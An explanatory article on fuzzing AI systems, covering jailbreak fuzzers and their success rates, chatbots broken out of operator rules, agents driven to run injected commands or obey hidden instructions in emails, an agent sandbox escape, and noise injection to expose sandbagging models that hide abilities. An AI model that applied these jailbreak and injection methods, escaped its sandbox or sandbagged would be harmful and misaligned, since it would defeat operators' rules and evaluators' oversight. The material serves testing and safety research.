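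The number of security flaws is less certain. FUEL's 14 CVE identifiers cover 13% of its reports, and seven of the 14 have a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, which counts as high. But an identifier doesn't show that anyone has used the flaw in an attack, or that an attack would be easy. One of the 14 is for the compiler bug that changed −1.7754 to −2.3608. Another is for a TensorFlow bug that makes compilation fail for a model with a particular setting, so an attacker would need some influence over which model the victim compiles. DFUZZ and FlashFuzz found memory errors, which attackers can sometimes exploit, but neither study counts how many of its bugs are security flaws.

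Across the three library fuzzers, developers had fixed 64 of 133 reported PyTorch bugs (48%) but only 5 of 55 TensorFlow bugs (9%). These totals may count some bugs twice, and some reports were more recent than others. *May the Feedback Be with You!* attributes the difference to PyTorch's more active developers, who confirm and fix problems faster.

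## How are language models fuzzed with prompts?

When a fuzzer targets a language model, each test is a prompt or a whole conversation. Suppose a railway company runs a customer chatbot and instructs it to help with tickets and delays but never to promise a refund, because only staff can approve one. The company wants to know whether an ordinary customer could get the chatbot to promise a refund anyway.

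The fuzzer starts from a few dozen seeds, perhaps questions from old customer emails. One of them is "My train was 40 minutes late. Can I get my money back?" The bot should explain how to apply and promise nothing. The fuzzer then mutates the question:

| Mutation | What the bot receives |
|---|---|
| Typing errors | "My trian was 40 mins late can i get my mony back" |
| Paraphrase | "I arrived 40 minutes after I should have. What will you pay me?" |
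| Change of language | "Mi tren llegó con 40 minutos de retraso. ¿Me devuelven el dinero?" |
| Longer dialogue | Questions about platforms and timetables, some friendly chat, then "So I'll get my money back, right?" |

The rule against promising a refund applies to all four. Suppose a judge model scores each reply 0 if the bot kept the rule, 1 if it bent the rule and 2 if it broke the rule. The first three variants score 0. In the longer dialogue the bot writes "I'm sure you'll get your money back", which scores 1, so the fuzzer keeps that dialogue as a new seed. In the next mutation, the customer adds that the rent is due on Friday. The bot replies "Don't worry, your £32 is on its way", which scores 2, and the fuzzer saves the conversation for a person to read.

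The middle grade gives the fuzzer a measure of progress, as code coverage did for the toy calculator. If the judge could only pass or fail a reply, the fuzzer could not have ranked the longer dialogue above the misspelt question.

### Which seed to try next

A fuzzer with many seeds needs a way to divide its tests among them. *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Digital Social Media* (2026) calls this seed scheduling and describes it as estimating how likely each seed is to reveal bugs. This is difficult because the fuzzer can only estimate that likelihood by using some of its tests on the seed.

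Suppose that 20% of the variants of the late-train question have broken the rule, and the fuzzer has 100 tests left and ten untried seeds. Using all 100 tests on the late-train question would produce an average of 20 failures. Now suppose that one of the untried seeds would fail 60% of the time and the other nine would never fail. Running three tests on each of the ten has about a 94% chance of producing at least one failure (1 − 0.4³). If the fuzzer then uses its last 70 tests on the seed with the highest failure rate so far, including the late-train question, it would find an average of about 42 failures in total. If none of the ten untried seeds ever failed, the same plan would find an average of only 14.

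One common rule for balancing the two is to pick the seed with the highest value of

failure rate so far + *c* √(ln *N* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of tests on that seed, *N* is the number of tests on all seeds, and *c* sets how strongly the fuzzer favours seeds it knows little about. Say *c* is 0.5 and the fuzzer has run 60 tests. The late-train question has failed 8 times in 40 and scores 0.36. A question about changing a ticket has not failed in 5 tests but scores 0.45, so the fuzzer tries it next. After three more tests without a failure, its score drops just below that of the late-train question, and the fuzzer goes back to the seed that works.

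Counting failures has a drawback, though, because twenty broken promises about late trains may all come from one weakness. A fuzzer that keeps returning to the same seed will reveal little about the bot's other rules.

### Simulated users who test a role

In *RoleFUZZER*, Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026) describe a fuzzer that tries to avoid this by tracking which kinds of user behaviour it has tested. They gave language models five roles: a tutor, a financial adviser, a job interviewer, a villain in a game, and an office agent that updates customer records. Each role had four rules. The tutor, for example, had to guide students without giving them the final answer. They tested Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B, whose weights are public, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

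RoleFUZZER measures coverage on a grid. It sorts users into four categories by what they want (such as information, or step-by-step guidance) and four by how they try to get it (such as being sociable, or steering the conversation). The categories come from earlier research on 1,200 real conversations between people and AI systems. Combining them with the four rules gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells. For example, one cell covers a chatty student who wants to be guided through a problem and whose deadline puts pressure on the rule against giving answers.

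A campaign had eight rounds, and each round went like this:

1. A planner designed 30 scenarios, most of them aimed at a particular cell. Each had a user with a background, a way of talking, and a goal that conflicted with one of the rules.
2. A simulated user held a conversation of up to eight turns with the target.
3. A monitor read each of the user's messages before the target saw it, and asked for a new one if a real person in that situation would not have written it. It had 16% of the messages revised.
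4. A judge scored every reply against all four rules, using grades like those for the railway bot.
5. The planner used the scores to design the next round.

OpenAI's GPT-5-mini simulated the user in the fuzzer's conversations. The researchers withheld the judge's scores from it so that it could not adjust its wording to whatever the judge counted as a failure. They wanted to find failures that real users might cause. Human raters found 87% of the simulated messages natural enough.

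The planner also divided conversations between cells with few tests and variants of scenarios that had already caused trouble. The share for cells with few tests fell from 40% in the first round to 25% in the last, while the share for variants rose from 45% to 60%. The remaining 15% always came from a fixed set of seeds, without any steering.

The table shows the share of conversations in which the target clearly broke a rule at least once. It lists the rules with the most striking results.

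| Role and rule | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor: never give the final answer | 84% | 28% | 41% |
| Financial adviser: put the client's interests first | 37% | 24% | 9% |
| Interviewer: keep to a structured assessment | 81% | 11% | 19% |
| Office agent: respect the order of authority | 33% | 3% | 3% |
| Villain: respect the player's safety signals | 58% | 62% | 4% |
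| Villain: stay in character | 4% | 20% | 73% |

Most failures happened because the models gave users what they asked for. In one conversation, a student brought the tutor a calculus problem minutes before a quiz, and the tutor offered to work through it together but then solved all of it. Models broke rules much less often when those rules rarely conflicted with what users wanted, and no model clearly broke the tutor's confidentiality rule in more than about 3% of conversations.

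Models playing the villain failed in opposite ways. Qwen and Gemma often stayed menacing after the player had signalled discomfort, while Claude Haiku usually respected the signal but broke character. Ghate and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that each model reverts to behaviour learned in training, and that Claude's caution conflicts with a role that requires menace.

Longer conversations also exposed more failures. Averaged over the tutor's four rules, Qwen had clearly broken the rule under test in 22% of conversations after one turn and in 48% after seven. For the office agent, the figures were 1% and 27%. A fuzzer that sent only single prompts would have missed most of these failures.

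Many of the failures could be reproduced. When a scenario had made Qwen clearly break a rule, new variants of it broke the same rule again 59% to 69% of the time, depending on the role. For Claude Haiku this ranged from 10% for the office agent to 86% for the villain. (Its tutor reached 100%, but on only two variants.)

The planner designed its users to put pressure on the rules, so these percentages don't estimate how often real users would see a failure. They are also only a rough guide to which model is best, because each campaign adapted to its own target, so the three models faced different conversations, and each pair of role and model had only one campaign.

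The judge's accuracy is less of a worry here than in many other studies. On clear breaches, the judge agreed with human raters 90.7% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other (91.0%), though high agreement is easier to reach when most replies keep the rules, as they did here. For the office agent, the researchers also checked which customer records the agent had changed, which did not require anyone to interpret a conversation. The results closely matched the judge's verdicts on three of the four rules. On the fourth, many of the breaches were steps the agent had skipped, which the saved records could not confirm or rule out.

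### What the grid added

Ghate and colleagues compared RoleFUZZER with three simpler methods. All 15 RoleFUZZER campaigns covered at least 89% of the grid, while the fixed seeds alone covered 14% to 41%. When the researchers removed the grid and asked the planner for difficult users, coverage was 39% to 69% for the same number of conversations.

A method designed to cover the grid will score well on it, so these figures are weak evidence by themselves. A better comparison grouped the conversations by how similar their text was, instead of by the grid. RoleFUZZER's users reached 27 of 32 groups, compared with 19 without the grid, and its campaigns found 26% more types of failure on average. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for neuron coverage in language models, perhaps because the grid describes behaviour that people recognise as different.

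The third method kept the grid but picked its cells at random. It also covered most of the grid, but in the campaigns where it passed 90% coverage, it needed an average of 193 conversations, compared with 116 for RoleFUZZER. Much of the benefit therefore came from having a list of behaviours to work through, and RoleFUZZER's method of choosing what to test next mainly saved time.

### From roles to safety training

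The same loop can test whether a model follows its safety training. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output that this training should prevent. GPTFuzzer applied fuzzing to jailbreaks in 2023, and LLM-Fuzzer followed in 2024. Such tools generally start from existing jailbreak prompts, reword, lengthen or shorten them, and use the results to decide which new versions to develop further. This replaced some of the slow work of writing each prompt by hand.

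*NeuronFuzz* (2026) points out a weakness in this approach. A well-trained model refuses almost every variant, and because all the refusals look the same to the fuzzer, it can't tell which prompts came close to working. AFL had the same problem with programs that compare a whole password at once. *NeuronFuzz* therefore argues for a signal that distinguishes prompts before the model replies, which would require access to more than the chat window.

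Studies from 2026 mostly report the success rate and the number of queries, or prompts sent to the target. The success rate is the share of harmful requests for which at least one prompt gets an answer that the judge accepts as harmful. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested six open models and three commercial ones in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*. They report success rates of 84% on GPT-4o and 94% on GPT-3.5 with a limit of 25 queries, and a 90% success rate with over 70% fewer queries than rival methods.

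*TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 98.2% on twelve open models and 90% on five commercial ones. It adds a third measure, the loss of accuracy on ordinary tasks, which averaged 1.1%. Accuracy matters because a test that makes a model incoherent does not show that the model would give anyone useful help.

Such high rates are weak evidence about the newest models. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and GPT-4o from 2024, and companies have retrained their models against known jailbreaks since then. Researchers often test open models because they can run them cheaply and inspect them, but these models may have weaker protection than a commercial service that also filters its inputs and outputs.

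### Random variations and the number of attempts

Unguided fuzzing can also succeed. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found that the success rate rises predictably with the number of random variations of a prompt. A curve fitted to 1,000 attempts forecast the success rate after 7,200 to 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. When they resent a prompt that had worked once, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time.

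Later work has questioned whether the curve has a fixed shape. The shape depends on the mix of easy and hard requests in the test set. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success on half the requests and a 0.1% chance on the other half. The detection formula from earlier gives an overall success rate of 33% after 10 attempts, 55% after 100 and 82% after 1,000. Nearly all the easy requests have succeeded by the hundredth attempt, so the later rise comes from the hard ones.

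In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) found this kind of drift on real models. Hughes and colleagues had fitted a power law, in which a fixed exponent sets how fast the curve changes, but in Biroli's data the exponent kept growing with the number of attempts. Halder and colleagues reported in 2026 that the curve eventually switches to a faster, exponential form. Biroli attributes that switch to small test sets, since in a set of 400 requests the end of the curve depends on the single hardest one.

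Biroli's own formula describes how difficulty varies across requests. When fitted to 100 variations per request on two small Qwen models, it predicted to within a factor of about 1.2 the share of requests for which no variation had worked, at up to 10,000 variations. An earlier formula was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and almost 2 on the other.

All of Biroli's targets were open models with 3 to 9 billion weights, and most of the experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt instead of changing its text. On the same replies, one of the two judges flagged 4.4% as unsafe and the other, HarmBench, flagged 0.3%. A person who checked a sample without seeing the verdicts found that only 14% of the replies flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by HarmBench. The curve kept its general shape under both judges, but the measured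 success rate at any point on it depended heavily on which judge Biroli used.

### Newer models, checked by people

Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on more recent models in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*. They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against the companies' system cards, which describe how a model behaves and how its developer tested it. They identified 56 safety claims in the cards and judged that prompts could test only 29. Most of the others concerned internal workings or tests that an outsider could not repeat.

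The 97 seeds were harmful requests from a public benchmark, and each model refused more than 95% of them. The fuzzer made small changes to the seeds, such as swapping a word for a synonym or rephrasing the sentence. It chose both the seeds and the changes at random, without using the models' replies. This produced 1,836 variants, which the researchers sent to both models. Three judges then voted on each reply.

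The judges flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but seemed to comply with a variant. Three people then read them all:

- In 159 cases, the change had removed the harmful intent, so there was nothing wrong with answering.
- In another 65, the readers found the intent unclear or could not agree on it.
- In the remaining 88, the request was still harmful, but the model had clearly complied in only 19.

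Only 6% of the alarms were real. In the roughly 3,400 tests that used variants of requests the model had refused, the judges reported failures in 9% and the people confirmed failures in 0.6%. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because nobody read the replies that the judges had passed.

As with altered images, unfair tests were much more common among the apparent failures. In a broad sample of the variants, 89% had kept their harmful intent, compared with only 28% of the flagged variants. Checking a random sample of a fuzzer's inputs can therefore make its failures look more trustworthy than they are.

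Repeating the tests would not have removed the false alarms. The researchers sent each flagged prompt four more times, and the judges also flagged about 80% of the new replies. A harmless question gets a helpful answer every time, and a judge that wrongly flags one such answer will probably flag the next.

The 19 failures contradicted six of the nine company claims that had at least one suitable seed and that a wrongly answered request could contradict. That doesn't mean the models were often unsafe, since one counterexample is enough to contradict a broad claim.

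### Does guided search beat random variation?

Moshood and colleagues confirmed at least one failure for 11 of 167 pairs of model and request, or 6.6%, while Chen and colleagues report 84% for GPT-4o. The two studies used a similar number of tests per request, at most 25 in one and about 20 on average in the other. But Moshood and colleagues tested newer models with different requests, used a search without guidance, and had people confirm each failure. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap, so it is not evidence that guidance makes a fuzzer twelve times as effective.

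A fair comparison would give guided and unguided fuzzers the same seeds, target, judge and budget. The random version of RoleFUZZER comes closest, but Ghate and colleagues report how quickly it covered the grid, not how many failures it found. Shen and colleagues report that their search strategy contributed significantly to their results, though this was on open models.

The budget also has to include everything the fuzzer uses. Chen and colleagues count queries to the target, which makes sense when a company limits how many prompts a user can send. But this count leaves out the computation used by a second language model, which their fuzzer runs to decide what to change. A tester with unlimited access to the target might do just as well by spending the same money on more random variants.

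Random variation is also a stronger baseline than it sounds. With 500 attempts per request, Hughes and colleagues succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests, depending on the model, when they varied the prompt as when they repeated it unchanged. If a guided fuzzer beats only the unchanged prompt, its whole advantage may come from varying the prompt rather than from the guidance.

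## How are self-driving systems and AI agents fuzzed?

A self-driving car makes many decisions a second, and each one affects what its sensors detect next. If it brakes late at one junction, it may enter the next in the wrong lane. A fuzzer therefore has to test a whole drive instead of a single decision. Each test is a scenario that specifies the road, the destination, the weather and the other traffic. The oracle is a rule about what happens during the drive, such as "the car never hits anything". An AI agent also works in steps, so a test might be a whole task, such as tidying a folder, and the rule might be that the agent never deletes a file outside that folder.

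### Making a simulated drive gradually harder

*DriveFuzz* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) fuzzed two driving systems in the CARLA simulator: Autoware, an open-source system that carmakers use, and Behavior Agent, which comes with CARLA. Both have separate parts that interpret the surroundings, plan a path, and steer and brake. DriveFuzz runs all the parts together, because a small error in one may do harm only when another relies on it.

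The 40 seeds were drives on empty roads in sunny weather, which the system under test could complete without trouble. From each seed, DriveFuzz works like this:

1. Add a vehicle, a pedestrian or a slippery patch of road.
2. Make several variants by changing the new item's position, speed or route, or by changing the weather.
3. Simulate each drive and check it against the rules. The car fails if it hits something, speeds, leaves its lane, runs a red light, or stands still for more than 60 seconds without a reason.
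4. If no variant fails, keep the one with the worst driving and return to step 1.

To compare the driving in step 4, DriveFuzz calculates

score = −(number of risky events + *c*/*d*).

The risky events are hard acceleration, hard braking, hard turns, and skids in which the car turns too much or too little for its steering angle. The distance *d* is the closest the car came to another road user, and *c* sets how much weight that distance has in the score. Suppose *c* is 1 and distances are in metres. A drive with one risky event and a closest distance of 5 metres scores −1.2. A drive with three risky events that passes a pedestrian at half a metre scores −5. Neither drive broke a rule, but the second was closer to an accident, so the fuzzer uses it as a starting point for new tests.

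Code coverage would have been a poor guide here. During six hours of fuzzing, the share of Autoware's code that had run soon levelled off at about 32%, but the car kept getting into new situations, including collisions.

A driving test can be unfair in the same way as an altered image. If a pedestrian suddenly appeared a metre ahead, no driver could stop in time. DriveFuzz therefore places all road users before the drive begins, keeps them apart, and limits their speed.

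### The bugs, and who was at fault

DriveFuzz exposed 34 bugs, of which 33 were new: 17 in Autoware, 13 in Behavior Agent and three in CARLA itself. Developers had confirmed ten by the time the paper appeared. Some were simple mistakes that stopped the car or caused a crash:

- Behavior Agent treated stop signs as red lights and waited for them to turn green.
- At the bottom of a steep hill, Autoware mistook the flat road ahead for an obstacle and stopped for good.
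- While turning, Autoware hit a stationary vehicle that partly blocked the junction. One part of the software measured the distance from the centre of the car, and another planned the path as if the car had no width, so neither allowed for the bumper. The crash happened only when the other vehicle was within a particular 66-centimetre range.

Other cases depend on what people expect of a driving system. Four of the bugs are failures to avoid vehicles or pedestrians approaching from the side or behind. The researchers count these as missing safety features, but a court might well blame the other driver.

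In six-hour campaigns on Autoware, DriveFuzz found an average of 19 failures when the driving score guided its search and 10 when it didn't. All 19 came from the same three bugs, two of which were failures to avoid someone approaching from the side or from behind. The experiment used one seed and three runs of each version. It shows that guided search found more failures, but not that it found more kinds of bug. The score can also be misleading, since a car that smoothly follows a false lane marking onto the pavement would still get a good score.

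A similar method for trained control policies did worse when other researchers checked it. A control policy repeatedly chooses the next action for a system such as a walking robot. In *MDPFuzz*, Pang, Yuan and Wang (2022) mutated the situation in which the policy starts. Their fuzzer kept a new starting situation if the policy then earned a lower reward, the score used in training, or if it led to an unfamiliar sequence of events. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the fuzzer and found that it usually exposed more failures without the rule about unfamiliar sequences. They also found serious errors in the original code. In one experiment, the code saved the end of each test instead of the start, so later tests began where an earlier one had failed or succeeded.

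### Starting again from a near miss

Most of a simulated drive is uneventful, so a fuzzer that starts every test from the beginning uses much of its time simulating uneventful driving. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes Foresee, a fuzzer that looks for near misses in drives that ended safely, then reruns just that part of the simulation with small changes. If a near miss took ten seconds of a 150-second drive, the fuzzer could try 15 variants in the time of one full run, ignoring setup time.

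The experiments showed that many safe drives contained near misses, and that small changes turned many of these into failures. The paper calls its evidence initial. The approach probably helps least with bugs that give no warning, such as one where a car drives normally until it reaches a stop sign and then never moves again.

### Does the same scenario fail twice?

A programmer can usually repeat a crash by giving the program the same input, but this is less reliable in a driving simulator. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially "flaky", so the same test could pass on one run and fail on the next. The causes included bugs in the simulator and in the software that draws its images. Mazouni and colleagues point out that CARLA also chooses at random which way other vehicles turn at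 junctions, and that testers can't control this.

Even in a perfectly repeatable simulator, test results can differ between runs if the system under test varies. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) gives the example of software that assigns lifts to passengers. The simulator is deterministic, but the software chooses lifts using a partly random search, so the same passengers can get different lifts on each run.

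A simulated driving scenario may end in a collision on some runs but not others, so an engineer who repeats it several times and sees it pass might dismiss a real bug. In guided fuzzing, a drive may also get a bad score by chance, leading the fuzzer to run many more tests on a scenario that is no more dangerous than the others. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) warns that a search which runs each test on only one simulator can produce flaky tests. It also cites studies in which the same scenario gave different results on different simulators.

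A second collision doesn't confirm a bug if it has a different cause from the first. For example, if a car first crashed because it misjudged its own width, a later crash on a slippery patch gives the engineer no information about that bug. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) starts from a failed scenario and generates variants that should fail for the same reason. After running them, it separates variants that fail for a different reason from those that don't fail or can't run properly.

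Sometimes the simulator causes the failure. In one DriveFuzz test, the car crashed into a building while turning left. Autoware had sent the right steering commands, but CARLA had not applied them properly.

### From the simulator to the road

When DriveFuzz was published, the failures it found had not yet been reproduced with a real vehicle, although this was planned. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, concludes that simulated failures may carry over only partly to physical vehicles. Engineers can then waste time on problems that exist only in the simulator.

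*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared real driving with ordinary simulation, simulation connected to vehicle hardware, and mixed reality, which combines real and simulated elements. Only mixed reality reproduced the failures that occurred in real driving. A driving system could therefore pass every scenario a fuzzer tries in an ordinary simulator and still fail on the road.

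The gap is probably smaller for some bugs than for others. In *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study at several companies, practitioners said that shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour are hard to simulate. The study notes that a simulator can be good enough to test how a car plans its path but not how it interprets its surroundings. By that reasoning, the stop-sign bug would probably occur on a real road because it is a mistake in the planning logic, but a failure caused by a simulated reflection might not.

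Some fuzzers change the sensor data directly. *FuzzSense* (2025) altered the points that a simulated laser scanner sent to Autoware. When the altered points were on or near the car's planned path, Autoware treated them as an obstacle. This error matters on a real road only if a faulty sensor or an attacker could produce similar points.

Companies also have practical reasons for not fuzzing this way. *From Research to Practice* (2026) reports that practitioners found AutoFuzz, another fuzzer for driving scenarios, promising. But many of their test scenarios were recordings of real drives, which their tools could not freely change.

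### Paths from a prompt to a dangerous command

An AI agent combines a language model with ordinary code. If a user asks for 1 + 1, the model might reply with the name of a calculator tool and the text "1+1", and the agent's code then runs the calculator. A programmer might take a shortcut and have the calculator run any text it receives as a program. This gives the right answer for "1+1", but a user who gets the model to pass on malicious code could take over the server.

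Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, built a fuzzer called AgentFuzz to find such paths from a user's prompt to a dangerous operation:

1. **Find the dangerous operations.** AgentFuzz searches the agent's code for commands that can run programs, query a database or contact other servers, and traces back which functions lead to each one.
2. **Write a seed prompt.** A language model reads the names of those functions and writes an ordinary request that should make the agent use them. For a function called "calculator", it might ask for the result of a sum.
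3. **Run the agent.** AgentFuzz records which functions the agent used and scores how close the prompt came to the dangerous operation.
4. **Mutate the prompt.** If the agent chose the wrong tool, a language model rewords the request. If it chose the right tool but the code rejected the text, AgentFuzz works out what text the code would accept and puts that into the prompt.
5. **Check for a failure.** AgentFuzz puts a harmless command into the prompt, such as one that prints the number 1, and checks whether it reaches the dangerous operation.

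The last step is a much stronger oracle than a judge model, because it checks what the code received instead of interpreting a reply.

The researchers tested AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source agents, all running on GPT-4o. The agents' code contained 828 places where a dangerous operation could occur. AgentFuzz reported 34 vulnerabilities in 14 of the agents, and manual checks confirmed all 34. LLMSmith, an earlier tool that mainly analyses the code to find possible paths, reported 342 vulnerabilities in the same agents, of which 10 were real. The researchers reported the vulnerabilities AgentFuzz found to the agents' developers, which led to 23 CVE identifiers, although one passage in the paper gives 27.

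A model that runs a harmless command might still refuse a harmful one, so Liu and colleagues replaced the harmless commands with malicious ones. All 34 vulnerabilities remained exploitable, though 14 required extra wording to get past the model's instructions or safety training, and five required breaking out of the restricted environment in which the agent ran code. Some developers had relied on telling the model to reject risky requests. A check in the code is safer, as is giving the agent a calculator that can only do arithmetic.

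The language model's rating in step 3, of how well the functions that ran match the intended path, was important to the search. Without it, AgentFuzz found 27 vulnerabilities, only one more than when it picked prompts at random. Distance through the code therefore helped little by itself, perhaps because agents often choose their tools while running, which makes the paths hard to map in advance.

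AgentFuzz probably missed more vulnerabilities than the paper's 97% detection rate suggests. That rate is based on a list of 35 vulnerabilities, 34 of which AgentFuzz itself had found. The researchers also checked a random sample of 83 places that AgentFuzz had passed as safe and found one real vulnerability. If vulnerabilities were as common in all the places it passed as in this sample, there would be about ten more, though an estimate based on a single case is very uncertain.

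One vulnerability needed two messages, because the agent stored the harmful text from the first and ran it after the second. AgentFuzz looks only for failures that a single prompt can cause. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) targets vulnerabilities that involve several tools in one workflow. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* uses a similar approach to AgentFuzz to find prompts that make an agent consume excessive resources, and reports 36 vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 widely used agents.

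### Tool descriptions and text from strangers

An agent can also fail without any crash or attack because its instructions are unclear. A language model usually relies only on a tool's written description to use it. If a booking tool's description asks for a date without giving the format, the agent might enter 4/3 for 4 March and the tool might book a room for 3 April.

The fuzzer ToolFuzz looks for mismatches between a tool's description and its behaviour. *PALADIN* (2025), a paper about helping agents recover from tool errors, reports that ToolFuzz found more than 20 times as many of these failures as simpler prompting methods across 67 tools, though that ratio depends heavily on how good the simpler methods were. *No Attack Required* (2026) fuzzes agent skills, which are packaged instructions for particular tasks, to find behaviour that violates a skill's specification.

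Agents also read emails, web pages and documents written by strangers, which may contain hidden instructions. *AgentFuzzer* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuzzer that mutates such text instead of the user's request. It needs only black-box access and repeatedly refines the texts that seem most likely to expose a weakness. The published version, *AGENTVIGIL*, reports success rates of 71% and 70% on two public sets of tests. As with other guided searches, these rates don't estimate how often an agent would obey an ordinary malicious email.

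### Slow tests and sealed environments

Testing a complete drive takes far longer than testing a call to an image library. DriveFuzz needed 150 seconds per drive on average, and the simulation took up 94% of that time. At this speed, four simulators running all week would complete about 16,000 drives. AFL ran that many tests on libjpeg-turbo in ten seconds. Putting an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on a failure rate requires 30,000 independent tests without a failure, which would take 52 days on a single simulator.

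Agents are slow too, because they wait for a language model at each step. AgentFuzz used about two hours of processor time for each vulnerability it found. Model fees were low, at no more than $6.90 per agent on average, but the researchers limited the search to five minutes for each dangerous operation.

Long tasks are also harder to repeat. If an agent has a 95% chance of making the same choice as before at each step, a 20-step task will follow the same path only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To reproduce a failure, a tester needs a record of every step, including what each tool returned. DriveFuzz keeps a similar record of the messages between the parts of the driving system so engineers can replay a failed drive.

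Fuzzing an agent can do real harm, unlike crashing a simulated car, because the agent may have access to real accounts. If a fuzzer tries thousands of requests on an agent connected to a company's email, the agent may send thousands of messages to customers. Testers therefore need a sealed environment with invented accounts, copies of files and no connection to outside systems. Liu and colleagues installed the agents on their own server and used no real users' data. The fake services have to behave like the real ones, or the test will have the same problem as a driving simulator with unrealistic reflections. Testers also need to check that the environment is sealed, since in five of the AgentFuzz cases the researchers got out of one meant to contain the agent's code.

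## Can noise added inside a model reveal what it hides?

The fuzzers described so far change a system's input. In AI safety research, fuzzing can also mean keeping the prompt the same and randomly changing a language model's activations or weights, which some researchers call "getting the model drunk". Testers do this to find out whether the model is hiding something, such as an ability or a goal. They test many random changes, hoping that some will bring out an answer the model would normally withhold.

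Most of this work concerns sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability on a test. AI companies test whether a new model could, for example, help someone break into computers, and use the results to decide which safeguards it needs. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a company could underestimate the danger from a sandbagging model and release it with too few safeguards.

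Hiding an answer may be easier to disrupt than knowing it. A model that deliberately gets a question wrong may first work out the right answer and then avoid giving it. According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), adding noise inside a model can reveal hidden abilities because it disrupts whatever makes the model underperform, while the abilities partly survive. An honest model isn't underperforming on purpose, so noise should only make its answers worse.

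This reasoning may not apply to every sandbagging model. A model trained to imitate a weaker one directly might never work out the right answer, so the noise would have no separate step to disrupt.

### How much noise to add

In the simplest version, the tester picks one layer of the network and changes its activations from *h* to

*h*′ = *h* + *R* *u*.

Here *u* is a vector, or list of numbers, that points in a random direction and has length 1, and *R* sets the size of the change. Suppose a layer has only two units, with activations 3 and 4, and *u* is (0.6, −0.8).

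| *R* | Activations after the change | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.006 and 3.992 | The model answers as before |
| 1 | 3.6 and 3.2 | The answer may change but still make sense |
| 20 | 15 and −12 | The random vector swamps the original, and the model writes gibberish |

The useful sizes, if there are any, lie between the two extremes, and testers have to find them separately for each model.

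Another version adds a separate random number to every activation. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) did this in all layers at once, drawing the numbers from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The small changes add up, so in a layer of 4,096 units, a σ of 0.005 gives a random vector with a length of about 0.32 (0.005 × √4,096).

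The useful range of noise levels can be narrow. Shahani and Scheutz gave a small reasoning model 15 problems from a mathematics competition. It solved 4 without noise and an average of 4.2 when σ was 0.005, but only 1.8 at 0.007 and 0.8 at 0.008.

Testers can also add noise to the weights. The same change then applies to every prompt until they restore the original weights.

### The first tests

In 2024, Clymer, Juang and Field used noise to look for models that faked good behaviour. They fine-tuned 648 language models (trained them further on new examples) to be either benign or malicious. They then tried to tell which model in a pair was malicious, using only prompts that both answered the same way. Adding a random vector to a middle layer worked best of the strategies they tried.

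Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025, first released in 2024) applied the idea to sandbagging in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. They added noise to the weights of models that they had prompted or trained to do badly on multiple-choice tests. Some patterns of noise raised these models' scores, while noise tended to lower the scores of models that weren't sandbagging. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* describes a small replication on an open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with school maths questions. Again, only some patterns restored the model's ability, so a tester who tried just one could easily have missed that ability.

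To measure the effect, Tice and colleagues used the **improvement ratio**, written ξ:

ξ = (highest accuracy in any noisy run) / (average accuracy without noise).

If a model scores 30% without noise and 60% in its best noisy run, ξ is 2. But the ratio can exceed 1 even when noise has no effect, because it compares the best of many runs with an average one. Suppose a model gets half of 100 questions right on average, and its score varies by about 5 percentage points from run to run. The best of 20 runs would score about 59%, which gives a ratio of 1.19. A tester therefore needs to know what ratio an honest model would get from the same number of runs.

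### Prompted and trained sandbagging

In later experiments, from 2025, one of the paper's co-authors put noise in the activations instead. He added random vectors to one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger version of the model used in the replication.

One test gave the model a misleading hint. The prompt contained several solved maths questions with a square beside each correct answer, then a new question with the square beside a wrong one. The model usually picked the marked answer but usually didn't mention the square when asked why. Adding noise inside the model made it mention the square more often. When the solved questions had no squares, the noisy model never mentioned one, so the noise was not producing the word by chance.

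In another test, the prompt told the model to answer arithmetic questions like a toddler who can't count. Noise clearly increased the number of correct answers when the model had to answer immediately. It helped less when the model could reason step by step, partly because the model tended to ignore the instruction and solve the problem properly.

Noise did much worse on a password-locked model, which is trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Researchers use such models as stand-ins for real sandbaggers because the password lets them check that the hidden ability exists. On 32 harder maths problems, noise produced no improvement when the model always chose its most likely next word. When the model chose its words more randomly, the best of 100 random vectors gave a small improvement, but picking the best of 100 exaggerates a gain in the same way the improvement ratio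 does.

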